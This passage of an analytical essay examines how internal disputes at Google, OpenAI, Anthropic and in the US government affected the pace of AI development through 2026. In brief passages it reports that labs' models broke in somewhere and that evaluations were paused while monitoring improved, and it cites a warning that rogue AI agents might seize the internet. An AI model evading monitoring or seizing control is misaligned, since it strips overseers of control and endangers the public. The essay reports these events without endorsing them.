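Google Brain had trouble concentrating its chips on a single large job, according to David Luan, a former OpenAI vice president of engineering who led Google's work on language models for a year before leaving in 2022. In Latent Space's *Why Google failed to make GPT-3*, he described a "Brain Credit Marketplace" in which each researcher received credits to buy chips at prices that depended on demand. Anyone who wanted to run a giant job had to persuade 19 or 20 colleagues not to do any work.

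This matters because the size of the biggest training run is

total compute × the share that one project can get.

If a Brain researcher could get a twentieth of Brain's chips and an OpenAI team could get half of OpenAI's, Brain needed ten times as many chips as OpenAI to match its run. Luan said he woke up stressed every day while OpenAI was scaling up GPT-3 because he expected Google to get there first. In his view, Google would have destroyed OpenAI if it had given Noam Shazeer half of its TPUs.

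Luan helped run the team that won, so he has some reason to credit its focus. Dean only partly agreed with him when Latent Space raised the subject again in 2026, but said he had once written a one-page memo calling it stupid to split Google's compute and best people among separate efforts. Brain had language models, other groups in Brain and Google Research had models that also handled images, and DeepMind had its own versions of both. Dean proposed a single effort, which became Gemini. His admission is more credible because he helped lead the organization he is criticizing, though it also lets him credit his own memo.

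On April 20, 2023, Google merged its Brain and DeepMind labs into Google DeepMind under Hassabis. Pichai said that one team with Google's computing power behind it would "significantly accelerate" progress (Alba and Love, 2023, *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain*). Dean became chief scientist and stopped managing large teams. Google announced the first Gemini models that December.

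Published training runs give a rough estimate of the delay the split caused. Training a model takes about 6 × parameters × tokens operations, where tokens are the word fragments the model reads. Developers at the time often used MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects.

| Model | Developer | Announced | Parameters | Tokens | Operations | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | May 2020 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.2 × 10^23 | 44% |
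| Gopher | DeepMind | December 2021 | 280 billion | 300 billion | 5.0 × 10^23 | 60% |
| Chinchilla | DeepMind | March 2022 | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10^23 | 68% |
| PaLM | Brain and Google Research | April 2022 | 540 billion | 780 billion | 25 × 10^23 | 69% |

If Google had added the compute used to train Gopher, Chinchilla and its chatbot LaMDA to PaLM's training run, that run would have used about 1.6 times as much compute. The compute used in the largest training runs grew about fivefold a year, so this increase equals roughly 15 weeks of growth. Splitting the final training runs between two labs therefore explains only a small part of Google's lag.

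Splitting knowledge between teams may have caused more delay than splitting compute. DeepMind's researchers found with Chinchilla that developers had been making models too big and training them on too little text. They recommended about 20 tokens for each parameter, while PaLM had fewer than two. By DeepMind's rule, PaLM's compute would have trained a model of about 145 billion parameters on 2.9 trillion tokens. Chinchilla nearly matched PaLM on MMLU, though PaLM used 4.3 times as much compute. That difference is about eleven months of growth if training compute increases fivefold a year.

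That is an upper estimate. PaLM was further ahead on some other tests, and Google must have planned its training before DeepMind published. There is no public evidence of when Brain's researchers learned of the result, or whether a merged lab would have waited for it. The two labs were also trying different approaches to an uncertain problem, as Nelson recommended, and one of them made a valuable discovery.

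The split probably slowed Google's language models by between a few months and a year, from about 2020 until the end of 2023. It's less clear that conflict was the reason. Luan describes a quota system and Dean describes scattered projects, but neither describes a fight. Two organizations following their usual routines would have produced much the same result, as Allison's organizational process model predicts.

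The division may have slowed the field or sped it up. If Luan's fears were justified, a more focused Google would have built something like GPT-3 before OpenAI did, and the field lost that time. But DeepMind published the Chinchilla results, which every other lab could use immediately.

### Google's slump in 2026

Merging the labs did not end the arguments over priorities. Google took the lead with Gemini 3 in November 2025 but soon lost it to Anthropic and OpenAI. In May 2026 it promised to release Gemini 3.5 Pro the next month, but it missed that date and another in mid-July. The model was still unreleased on August 10, when *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) reported three missed deadlines.

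In a Reuters report, reprinted in CTech as *Sergey Brin is pushing Google to go all in on Gemini*, two sources inside Google said that limited compute and disagreements among Gemini's many project leaders had left coding and some other important areas with too few resources. Four sources said that bureaucracy made Google slower to release models than its rivals. Google declined to comment on those claims.

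Three DeepMind engineers told Nolan that the company had failed to make coding a priority. One dated the mistake to summer 2025, when Google was focused on protecting its search traffic and beating OpenAI's chatbot. A spokesperson acknowledged that Google needed to improve in coding and said its teams were working on it.

Axios' *Google's slump in AI race driven in part by low morale* reports that half a dozen current and former employees blamed low morale for the slump. Some linked the low morale to Google's Pentagon contract and others to burnout from always being one step behind. Google disputed that morale was hurting its models, saying that fewer of its AI staff were leaving than a year earlier and that more than 90% of the people it offered AI jobs accepted.

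Some of these explanations are better evidence of internal conflict than others. The claim that project leaders disagreed barely passes the first step of the test, because nobody has named the leaders or said what each wanted. A wrong guess about which abilities would matter isn't a conflict. The engineer who said that Google "dropped the ball" on coding added that by the time people notice such a mistake, months have passed, and "then it also becomes political", so on that account the quarrels followed the failure.

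Google's cloud business is a better candidate because it rents out the same TPUs that DeepMind uses for training. Reuters' sources described tension between the two over a limited supply. Kan, Brookhart and colleagues (2026), of the research firm SemiAnalysis, called this a long-term failure for DeepMind and a short-term gain for Google Cloud, whose revenue they said had more than doubled in a year. If the cloud business took a fifth of the chips that Gemini would otherwise have used, the formula gives a 13-week delay at 2.5-fold growth, but nobody outside Google knows the real share.

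Anthropic announced in October 2025 that it would use up to a million of Google's TPUs, so a chip that DeepMind loses to Google Cloud may well end up training or running Claude. That delays Google and helps the competitor that overtook it, but it redirects compute within frontier AI rather than removing it.

On August 5 Pichai reorganized DeepMind. Hassabis became chairman, and his deputy, Koray Kavukcuoglu, took over the lab, with the final say on major decisions. Dean and Oriol Vinyals, two of Gemini's technical leads, left to start a company. Google Cloud executives expected Kavukcuoglu's appointment to ease the argument over TPUs. A DeepMind engineer told Nolan that when something at Google isn't working, the usual solution is a huge reorganization and a reallocation of compute.

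In late October Artificial Analysis ranked Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first among all models, about eleven months after Gemini 3 took the lead. Most of the important decisions about the model came before the new management, since Google said less than a week after the reorganization that it had already begun training Gemini 4. The quick recovery also counts against the idea that bureaucracy had crippled the lab, since Google can't have removed much bureaucracy in eleven weeks.

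The slump slowed Google, delaying Gemini 3.5 Pro by at least two months. It is uncertain how much of the slowdown came from conflict, and a bad bet on chat probably explains more of it. Anthropic and OpenAI were ahead at the time, so the field as a whole slowed little or not at all.

### Microsoft's hold on OpenAI's computers

A lab that rents its computers also has to bargain with the company that owns them. When Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019, it became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, so OpenAI couldn't turn to another provider if Microsoft was slow to supply more computing power.

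By 2024 OpenAI wanted more compute than it was getting from Microsoft. That June it arranged to use Oracle's data centers, formally as an extension of Microsoft's cloud. In October The Information reported that Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, had told shareholders that Microsoft wasn't moving fast enough. The same month, Altman told users on Reddit that limited compute was forcing hard decisions about which ideas to pursue. Microsoft had its own customers to serve and was spending heavily on data centers for a partner whose revenue was still small.

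Microsoft loosened the terms in two steps. In January 2025 it gave up its exclusive right to supply new capacity but kept a right of first refusal, so OpenAI had to offer it each new order before going to anyone else. It also let OpenAI build its own capacity, mainly for research and training. By that summer, relations were bad enough that OpenAI executives had discussed accusing Microsoft of anticompetitive behavior, according to the Wall Street Journal. The companies responded with a joint statement that talks were continuing and that they were optimistic about working together for years. In October 2025 Microsoft gave up the right of first refusal as well, and OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of its cloud services.

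OpenAI signed with other suppliers as soon as it could. It agreed a contract of nearly $12 billion with the cloud company CoreWeave in March 2025 and a much larger one with Oracle later that year. In early October, Brockman and Lisa Su, the chief executive of the chip maker AMD, toured television studios to promote a deal between their companies (Goldman, 2025, *Meet the power broker of the AI age*). OpenAI signed with Amazon's cloud business in November.

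One visible delay at OpenAI came in February 2025, when Altman said the company was "out of GPUs" and released GPT-4.5 to its most expensive subscription first. Other paying users got it about a week later. This release delay happened just after exclusivity ended, when none of the new capacity could have been ready.

A delay in research is plausible but harder to show. Data centers take a year or more to build, so if Microsoft had relaxed its terms in early 2024, some of the capacity that OpenAI gained in 2025 might have arrived up to a year sooner. Suppose the delay left OpenAI with 20% fewer chips. At threefold annual growth, it would have been 11 weeks behind until the new capacity arrived. But Nvidia's chips were scarce everywhere in 2024, so OpenAI might not have found many more from another supplier.

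Microsoft's terms may have slowed OpenAI a little between 2024 and the middle of 2025, but they probably mostly pushed it toward other suppliers. The exclusive deal had also sped the company up in its first years because it came with Microsoft's money and machines.

Once OpenAI could buy compute from any provider, its main difficulty became paying for it. It had roughly $600 billion of data-center commitments from deals Altman signed in 2025, and in early 2026 it missed its revenue target for the quarter. The Decoder's *OpenAI misses revenue targets as Anthropic and Google close in* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the board, as well as Friar, had doubts about his strategy of locking in ever more capacity. Altman and Friar dismissed the reports of disagreement in a joint statement. A finance chief who won that argument would slow OpenAI's compute growth more than Microsoft seems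 to have done, and would do so as a deliberate policy.

### Did one big bet speed up language models?

Luan and Dean both think Google lost time by spreading its compute too thinly, and OpenAI's leaders concentrate theirs on principle. People who worked on other research at OpenAI and FAIR give accounts that fit this. So concentrating compute probably sped up language models at the expense of other research.

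This seems right for the years around GPT-3. The method was already known, and the main question was whether a much larger model would be much better. Only a large run could answer that, so a lab that split its chips equally among its researchers couldn't find out.

The argument for concentrating compute is weaker for later years, because concentration only helps if the lab has picked the right goal. Google had a single Gemini program in 2025 but aimed it at chat while its rivals were improving at coding. Meta put its money and its best-paid researchers into one lab and still took ten months to produce a credible model.

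Taking chips away from side projects might also deprive a lab of its next good bet. Chen said that when OpenAI decided to work on reasoning, more than two years before the interview, the idea was very unpopular because the existing methods were working so well. That work led to o1, which beat GPT-4o by 15.5 points on Anthropic's internal index. If that index and Epoch AI's are on comparable scales, reasoning was worth about a year of ordinary progress, compared with the five to 11 weeks that language models might gain from taking every chip away from side projects.

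That comparison is a little unfair, since most side projects don't succeed as o1 did. But if one in ten did and the other nine produced nothing, the ten together would be worth a year of progress. They would be a net gain as long as the chips they used delayed the main work by less than a year. This depends heavily on the success rate, which nobody has measured, and a lab's leaders might reasonably believe the rate is closer to one in a hundred.

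Luan described a research leader's job as something like managing a portfolio, not putting everything into one project. The leader moves resources toward the ideas that are working and shuts down those that aren't, while leaving researchers some room to follow their own ideas. The transformer came out of that kind of self-directed research at Google, when small groups of friends could write a paper together without needing a large share of the company's chips.

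Other fields have been harmed, but the harm is hard to measure because much of the evidence comes from people whose projects lost the competition for compute. OpenAI ended all its video work. At Google, several of the leaders who left in August 2026 had run teams with unusual freedom to do research unrelated to training Gemini, according to three of Reuters' sources. In the week after the reorganization, the company did not say what would happen to those teams.

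## Researchers who leave and researchers who protest

Tworek and LeCun left after losing arguments about what their companies should work on, as Shazeer had before them. Other researchers lose the same kind of argument, stay, and keep arguing. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), a book about what customers and members do when an organization gets worse, the economist Albert Hirschman called leaving "exit" and trying to change the organization from inside "voice."

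Hirschman wondered why the Nigerian railway ran badly for years even though trucks competed with it. He thought the customers who cared most about good service had switched to trucks first, so the railway lost the people who would have complained loudest, and public money made up for the lost revenue. Safety at an AI lab could suffer in the same way if its most worried researchers leave first.

Hirschman also noticed that people don't always escape a problem by leaving. An official who resigns over a war still lives in the country that is fighting it, and a researcher who thinks AI might kill everyone is no safer after resigning. That is a reason to stay and argue, though Hirschman warned that people in this position easily persuade themselves that things would be worse without them.

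### Who can afford to argue

Top researchers are scarce, and rival labs would hire them at once. Curi reports that competition for them in 2025 drove pay for a few into the hundreds of millions of dollars. An OpenAI investor told her that chief executives have to take safety seriously and accept regulation to keep these researchers.

The risk of losing money also discourages protest. Until May 2024, OpenAI threatened in its exit papers to take away equity that departing staff had already earned unless they promised not to criticize the company. Altman apologized after Vox published the terms, and OpenAI dropped them. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a letter asking labs to give up such agreements. Six of them withheld their names, according to The Hill.

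Frontier research needs a huge number of chips, so a researcher who leaves but wants to keep doing it has to join another frontier lab or raise billions of dollars. Either way, the work continues somewhere else. Threatening to leave is therefore a powerful way for researchers to change their own lab's direction, but a much weaker way to slow down every lab.

Losing a few researchers will also matter less if AI systems do more of the research. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*.

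### From OpenAI to Anthropic

Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice president of research, left in December 2020 and founded Anthropic in 2021 with his sister Daniela and several colleagues. OpenAI's announcement was friendly and said the group expected to do less product development and more research. On a podcast in 2024, Amodei said the disagreement was about how to commercialize AI. He denied the common claim that the founders had objected to the Microsoft deal or to selling AI at all, pointing out that he had helped to commercialize GPT-3.

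His group did not always favor caution. In *Empire of AI* (2025), the journalist Karen Hao describes Amodei pushing to train GPT-3 on all ten thousand chips of a new Microsoft supercomputer at once, while some colleagues wanted smaller steps. He reasoned that OpenAI should get well ahead and hold back the release.

The departures included the first two authors of the GPT-3 paper, so one might expect OpenAI to have slowed down. GPT-3 had followed GPT-2 by only 15 months, while GPT-4 took another 34 to come out. However, each step up in size needs a bigger computer, and Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10^25 operations, 68 times as many as GPT-3. At fivefold growth a year, such an increase takes

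ln(68) / ln(5) = 2.6 years, or about 31 months.

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 27 months after it described GPT-3, roughly in line with the trend. The trend is a rather weak baseline, because OpenAI's own runs helped to set it and OpenAI might have beaten it without its internal divisions. Even so, the timing makes a delay of a year unlikely.

The split added a competitor, though it took about three years to matter. Anthropic had trained its first Claude model by the summer of 2022 and held it back, partly to avoid starting a race, but OpenAI started one that November. Claude caught up with GPT-4 in March 2024, and by 2026 the two companies were alternating in the lead.

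When OpenAI paused some of its training in August 2026, Anthropic kept going. Without Anthropic, OpenAI's nearest rival would probably have been Google, which was in its slump, and the pause might have delayed the field as much as it delayed OpenAI. So the quarrel of 2020 seems to have slowed OpenAI only a little, but it made the field harder to slow down later.

### Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines

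Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024, six months after he voted to fire Altman, and founded Safe Superintelligence the next month. The company said it would build only a safe superintelligence and sell no products before it had done so. Investors valued it at $32 billion in April 2025, and it had released nothing by the end of that year.

Murati left OpenAI in September 2024, on the same day as research leaders Bob McGrew and Barret Zoph. She said she wanted time to explore, and Altman said the three had decided independently and amicably. Her later testimony about Altman makes it likely that conflict played a part. She founded Thinking Machines, which raised $2 billion in 2025. Its first product, Tinker, helped customers adapt other companies' open models. In January 2026 Zoph and two colleagues returned to OpenAI, so the company recovered some of its lost talent within sixteen months.

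OpenAI released o1-preview four months after Sutskever left and announced its successor, o3, three months after Murati left. Both models were already in development, so the effect of losing skilled people would show up later. One sign of it came in late 2025, when Chen said that OpenAI had let its pretraining skills weaken and had spent six months rebuilding them. He blamed the company's shift of effort to reasoning models, but losing people who had led its largest training runs probably made the problem worse.

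Neither startup has led the field. Safe Superintelligence's $3 billion in funding is small next to OpenAI's commitments. Sutskever has argued, perhaps correctly, that the company has more research compute than its funding suggests, because the big labs spend so much on serving customers. So far, the two departures have added nominal competitors and made little difference to the pace of frontier AI.

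### Does another lab make the race less safe?

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models what happens when the same resources are divided among more firms. Each firm splits its resources between speed, which raises its chance of being first to build artificial general intelligence, and safety, which lowers the risk of catastrophe but slows the firm down. The model assumes that being first is enormously valuable and that a catastrophe hurts everyone, whichever firm causes it.

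A much simpler version than theirs shows how the mechanism works. Suppose n equal firms share a fixed pool, and each spends a fraction x of its share on speed. A firm's chance of winning is its part of the total spending on speed. If it wins, its AI is safe with probability 1 − x, and only a safe win pays. When every firm has chosen its best response to the others,

x = (n − 1) / (2n − 1).

Two firms each spend 33% on speed, three spend 40%, four spend 43%, and the figure approaches 50% as more join, so in this version adding a third firm does more harm than adding a tenth. The percentages depend on made-up assumptions, but the reason for the increase is general. A firm with one rival already has a good chance of winning, and it gives up some of that chance if it hurries and fails. A firm with many rivals has a smaller chance to begin with, so it has less to lose by cutting safety.

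Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that above a critical number of firms, firms keep racing even though reaching the goal has a negative expected value. As Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026), the university's public policy school, a firm that drops out still suffers any catastrophe its rivals cause, so it may as well stay in and hope to win. Hirschman made the same point about the official who resigns over a war but still suffers its consequences.

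Anthropic partly fits this model. It was at most the third serious contender when it started, and an additional firm matters most when there are few others. In February 2026 it gave up its promise to hold back unilaterally, on the grounds that rivals wouldn't hold back, as one would expect from the model.

The assumption of a fixed pool of resources fits the AI industry badly. Anthropic took some of OpenAI's people, but it also raised billions of dollars from Amazon, Google and others, and much of that money might not have gone to OpenAI. The number of people who can run the largest training runs is closer to fixed, as is the supply of chips over a year or so. In the model, giving each firm more resources always brings the finish closer, but it lowers the risk if there are few firms and raises it if there are many. Nobody knows whether the industry is above or below the number of firms at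 which the effect on risk reverses.

Anthropic's founders also meant it to be more careful than its rivals. In the model, such a firm should lead others to slow down too if it commits credibly to going slowly. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework three months after Anthropic's first scaling policy, which may be an example of this. But Anthropic didn't follow when OpenAI paused in 2026, although a pause of a few weeks is hardly the kind of commitment the model describes.

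The result depends a good deal on how the danger is modeled. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) models firms that push a dangerous activity further and further, at the risk of crossing an unknown threshold. In that model, the danger comes from having at least two competitors, and additional ones make every firm less reckless. Polborn, one of the economists behind the Chicago result, had therefore reached nearly the opposite conclusion a year earlier. Both models treat each firm as a single decision-maker, so they can't explain why a lab splits.

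### The petition

In one week of February 2026, safety researchers resigned publicly from both OpenAI and Anthropic (Barrett 2026, *AI safety shake-up*). The first large collective protest, a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*, came on July 28, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face hack. The statement asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately controlling the pace of automated AI development, but it didn't ask anyone to slow down yet.

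That day it had 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous, according to a copy saved by akrolsmir (2026, *Pacing the Frontier*). The total passed 1,200 within a day or so (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The signatories included Amodei, Pachocki, Chen, Sutskever and John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines.

The petition was an unusual protest because so many bosses signed it. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it, and Altman said OpenAI had helped with the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Meta was the only lab where it clearly set staff against the person in charge. Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, signed it, while Mark Zuckerberg argued the same day that preaching AI doom and centralizing control was itself more dangerous (Huxiu's *AI行业超千人联名请愿，请求美国政府建立AI发展速度调控机制*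 (2026)).

The signatories addressed a government because, in the statement's words, every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". The formula for field delay shows why. If the leading lab stops for 26 weeks and its rival is seven weeks behind, the field loses seven weeks and the leader ends up 19 weeks behind the rival. The leader gives up a lot for a short delay, so each lab would rather wait for the others. An agreement among American companies wouldn't bind a Chinese lab either. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent used the same reasoning to reach the opposite conclusion in September, when he said the United States couldn't pause because China wouldn't.

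Some critics saw the petition as an attempt by the leading labs to change the rules in their favor. Bueno de Mesquita is less cynical about such appeals but allows for self-interest, saying that firms may want common rules because they relieve the pressure to sacrifice safety. Schulman wrote that he would like the labs to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government gets involved.

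### Coxon's resignation

On September 8 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old who worked on pretraining at Anthropic, announced that he was resigning. He wrote that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI, where he had worked before, was acting responsibly. He also said he was leaving the industry, unlike those who left in 2021 and 2024. According to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026), he argued that the labs' safety work is inadequate to the pressure they are under, not that it is fake. He also thought that researchers who can see the danger carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop.

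Colleagues usually stay silent after resignations like this. This time Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right and put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years at more than 10%. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) reports that two other Anthropic researchers called the account "broadly accurate". Anthropic officially responded that it has some of the strongest safeguards in the industry.

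Coxon had been at Anthropic for only four months and left two months before any of his equity would have vested, so he had less reason than most to flatter the company or stay quiet. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors but expected that it would have to. Admitting he hadn't seen this hurts his case a little and makes the rest more believable, but it means his resignation is evidence of what some insiders fear, not of a particular shortcut.

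Four days later, Amodei published an essay calling for a slower pace. He warned that within six months, swarms of rogue AI agents might be able to seize control of the internet (CBS News' *Anthropic CEO calls for slowdown of AI development amid safety concerns*). On September 13 he said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. But Coxon had suggested that a temporary ban on improving models might be necessary, and Amodei wrote that pacing didn't mean halting training. According to paddo, the essay's launch involved four chief executives, which probably took more than four days to arrange.

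### What changed in policy

Researchers have most clearly succeeded in changing their companies' political statements and spending. At the end of September, Brockman dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some OpenAI researchers had openly criticized. This seems to be the dispute Lovely described, based on internal Slack messages. OpenAI also backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last minute, a bill in California requiring independent audits. Staff told Curi they had helped push the company from resisting regulation toward working with lawmakers.

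OpenAI's spokesperson agreed that there was a lot of internal debate but said the speed of its own technological progress drove its positions. People close to the companies told Curi that executives were adapting to a political backlash and wanted to shape rules they now considered inevitable. The canceled donation is the strongest evidence that the researchers had influence, since they had objected to that specific plan, while OpenAI's change of position on the bills had several possible causes. That change was also incomplete. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat mandatory audits in states including Massachusetts.

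### The October firings

On October 1 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate the Hugging Face hack, and Wang was a program manager on the safety team. OpenAI said they had mishandled sensitive information. It later called this a "breach of trust" and said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026)).

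The three answered in a four-page letter on October 8. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, the outside group OpenAI had asked to audit the incident. He said OpenAI told him, only verbally, that it was firing him for how he communicated with METR, and he replied that talking to METR was his job. Wang said she was told she was fired for opening an executive's email. By her account, OpenAI had given her access for recruiting, and its IT staff hadn't removed it when she asked. Balesni worked with other companies on keeping it possible to monitor AI systems, and according to the letter, he removed sensitive details before sharing anything. All three denied leaking concerns about the Astra model to The Information, according to Forlini.

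OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but it hasn't published any findings. Both accounts could be partly true, since a company can enforce a real rule more strictly against people who annoy it. The messages to METR, the written policy and records of how OpenAI treated similar breaches by other staff would largely settle the question. The three wrote that the firings had made current employees afraid to speak up. Whatever OpenAI's motive, its safety staff now have more reason to keep quiet or leave, as in the railway example.

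### Did protest slow any training?

None of these protests has a documented effect on the pace of capability work. The best candidate is OpenAI's pause in the summer of 2026, which stopped some training around the time of the petition. But the hack came before both, and Altman said within days of the petition's appearance that the hack had forced the company to pause. OpenAI and Anthropic also said, when each disclosed its models' break-ins, that they were pausing some evaluations while they improved their monitoring (MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026)).

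OpenAI's second pause, in September, is harder to assess because it came in the same month as Coxon's resignation and the fight over Brockman's donation. But two days before Coxon resigned, Pachocki wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. As chief scientist, he helps decide what OpenAI trains, so the company may have paused without pressure from staff. Even if staff did persuade him, the pause still counts as a policy decision.

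Anthropic doesn't seem to have slowed. The chart it published in December shows new internal models from August, September and November, the months around the resignation. One pretraining researcher leaving after four months wouldn't noticeably delay a large lab, and the colleagues who agreed with him kept their jobs.

Researchers could slow a lab much more by acting together, for instance if everyone who runs the largest training jobs stopped work for a month. The closest case was in November 2023, when most of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave and used the threat to bring back Altman. Staff who own shares in a company that is about to go public would lose money from a long delay, and those who fear a rival's AI more than their own have another reason to keep working. Finding a smaller effect would require messages in which executives discussed, before a pause, who might quit, or examples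 of training runs that started late because the people assigned to them had left or refused.

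## Government agencies and state AI programs

*Pacing the Frontier* called for the US government to help control the pace of AI development, but US officials had spent the spring of 2026 fighting over which of them should test new models.

Conflict among officials can slow a state's own AI programs in the same way it slows a lab. It can also delay rules for private labs, which may speed those labs up. If two agencies argue for a year over who will review new models, companies can release models without a review during that time. But the dispute speeds up the labs only if the government would otherwise have agreed on a stricter rule.

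### The fight over testing new models

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that could find and exploit unknown flaws in software on a large scale. The Commerce Department's small unit for testing such models, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), had a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report. That month Commerce chose Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, to run the center, then replaced him with Chris Fall while Burns was still being hired, according to Mitchell's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026).

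The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself* describes three factions. Commerce officials wanted to keep AI testing civilian. They argued that companies would stop volunteering their models if spy agencies did the tests, and that other countries would see the tests as a weapon. National security officials thought intelligence agencies should handle models that could break into computers, and the Office of the National Cyber Director proposed a large evaluation center under the Director of National Intelligence. Pro-industry aides thought any regulation risked the American lead over China. The article attributes the description of the dispute as a "knife fight" to people involved, but Zakrzewski, Nakashima and Tiku's *In turf battle over AI, U.S. spy agencies vie for more sway* attributes the phrase to one anonymous person.

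On May 5 CAISI announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. Days later the announcement disappeared from the website. Axios' *AI executive action stalled by infighting* cites a source who said the center's staff were told to take it down and given no reason. The White House and Commerce declined to say on the record why it was removed or whether the testing was continuing. Around the same time Kevin Hassett, the president's top economic adviser, suggested AI models might go through a process like the one for new drugs. The White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and David Sacks, the former AI czar, played this down, and Hassett later said nobody wanted a giant new bureaucracy.

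President Trump planned to sign an order on May 21 setting up voluntary reviews, and the White House had invited AI executives to the ceremony. He canceled it hours beforehand, saying he didn't want a "blocker" getting in the way of the lead over China. Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026) describes an overnight pressure campaign by Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Sacks. TechCentral.ie's *Division in the White House after Trump scraps executive order on AI* (2026) reports that two senior White House officials told Politico that Sacks had stopped the order with a phone call to the president. Sacks had left his White House job earlier in the year.

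Trump signed a very similar order on June 2. The draft would have let the government see a model for up to 90 days before the developer shared it with other trusted partners. The final order cut this to 30 days and added the Commerce Secretary to the list of officials to consult. Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vice President Vance now at the lobbying firm BGR (2026), thought Sacks had won a delay but "lost the war when practically the same document was signed anyway." The Next Web described a stronger draft, with a formal mandate for CAISI and reporting requirements for companies. BGR and Lennett compared the wording of the two versions, so their account is probably more reliable.

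The national security side won the argument about who decides which models the framework covers. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gives that decision to the director of the National Security Agency, with Commerce officials among the advisers. The order rules out any mandatory license. Later that month, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while agencies carried out the order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

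Commerce could still impose export controls, and on June 12 Secretary Howard Lutnick imposed them on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, which Anthropic then took offline. According to sources in Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026), officials had thought Lutnick was losing influence, and the confrontation restored it. Two weeks later, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners. The Center for American Progress, a think tank that regularly criticizes Trump, concludes in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the administration had built a licensing system in all but name, but concedes that acting against Mythos may have been legitimate.

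### What the dispute delayed

The table lists the delays that have known dates.

| What came late | From | Until | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signing of the executive order | May 21 | June 2 | 12 days |
| Public access to Anthropic's Fable 5 | June 12 | July 1 | 19 days |
| Clearance for a broad release of GPT-5.6 | June 26 | July 8 | 12 days |
| CAISI's public test reports | June | still paused in November | about five months |

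Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) gives the date of Fable's return. Mythos had come back a little earlier for a limited group.

The delay to the order is the only effect that internal conflict clearly caused. The order gave agencies 60 days to design the review framework, and they finished in early August, roughly on time. If Trump had signed in May, the deadline would have been July 20 instead of August 1, so the quarrel delayed the framework by about twelve days. The longest possible review was also 60 days shorter than in the draft, so a developer that used the whole window could release a model up to two months earlier. Infighting may plausibly have sped up releases in this case, although developers could have declined the longer review anyway.

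The delays to Fable and GPT-5.6 resulted from government decisions, so they count as policy under the test. Infighting may still have contributed, since Commerce might not have needed to improvise with export controls in June if the agencies had agreed on a procedure in April. But the administration also had a bitter dispute with Anthropic, which the Pentagon had labeled a supply-chain risk after the company refused to give the military unrestricted use of its models. That dispute could have led to the same result even without the infighting.

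There is no report that the dispute changed any lab's training. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* describes delayed releases and complaints from investors and executives who wanted predictable rules. While Fable was offline, Anthropic could have used some of its chips for research, though many customers presumably switched to other Claude models. The venture capitalist Paul Kedrosky called the government's intervention "hugely bearish" for investors, which could in theory slow later training by making it harder to raise money for chips. The intervention doesn't seem to have hurt Anthropic much, since the company still filed to sell shares in October.

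The officials kept fighting after the order. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross thought the Treasury had become too involved, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and his allies thought Cairncross wasn't acting urgently enough. In September, Commerce and the White House science office were competing for influence, according to Axios' *Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop* (2026). A White House spokesperson called that "fake news" and said the president's team was working closely together. But in October, a White House official blamed "coordination problems" with Commerce for a plan to have three senior officials from the testing center, by then renamed CAISSI, report to the White House, according to The Information, cited in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). Fall had resigned by November, and the center still had no permanent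 director.

A weak testing center could delay a company's release by making it wait for tests that a handful of people carry out, or it could lead to an early and less safe release if officials give up on the tests or clear models without doing them properly. The White House hadn't published the framework by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), so outsiders can't check which is happening.

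### Military AI offices

The United States government buys most of its advanced AI from private companies, so disputes inside the military mostly affect how soon soldiers and analysts can use a model.

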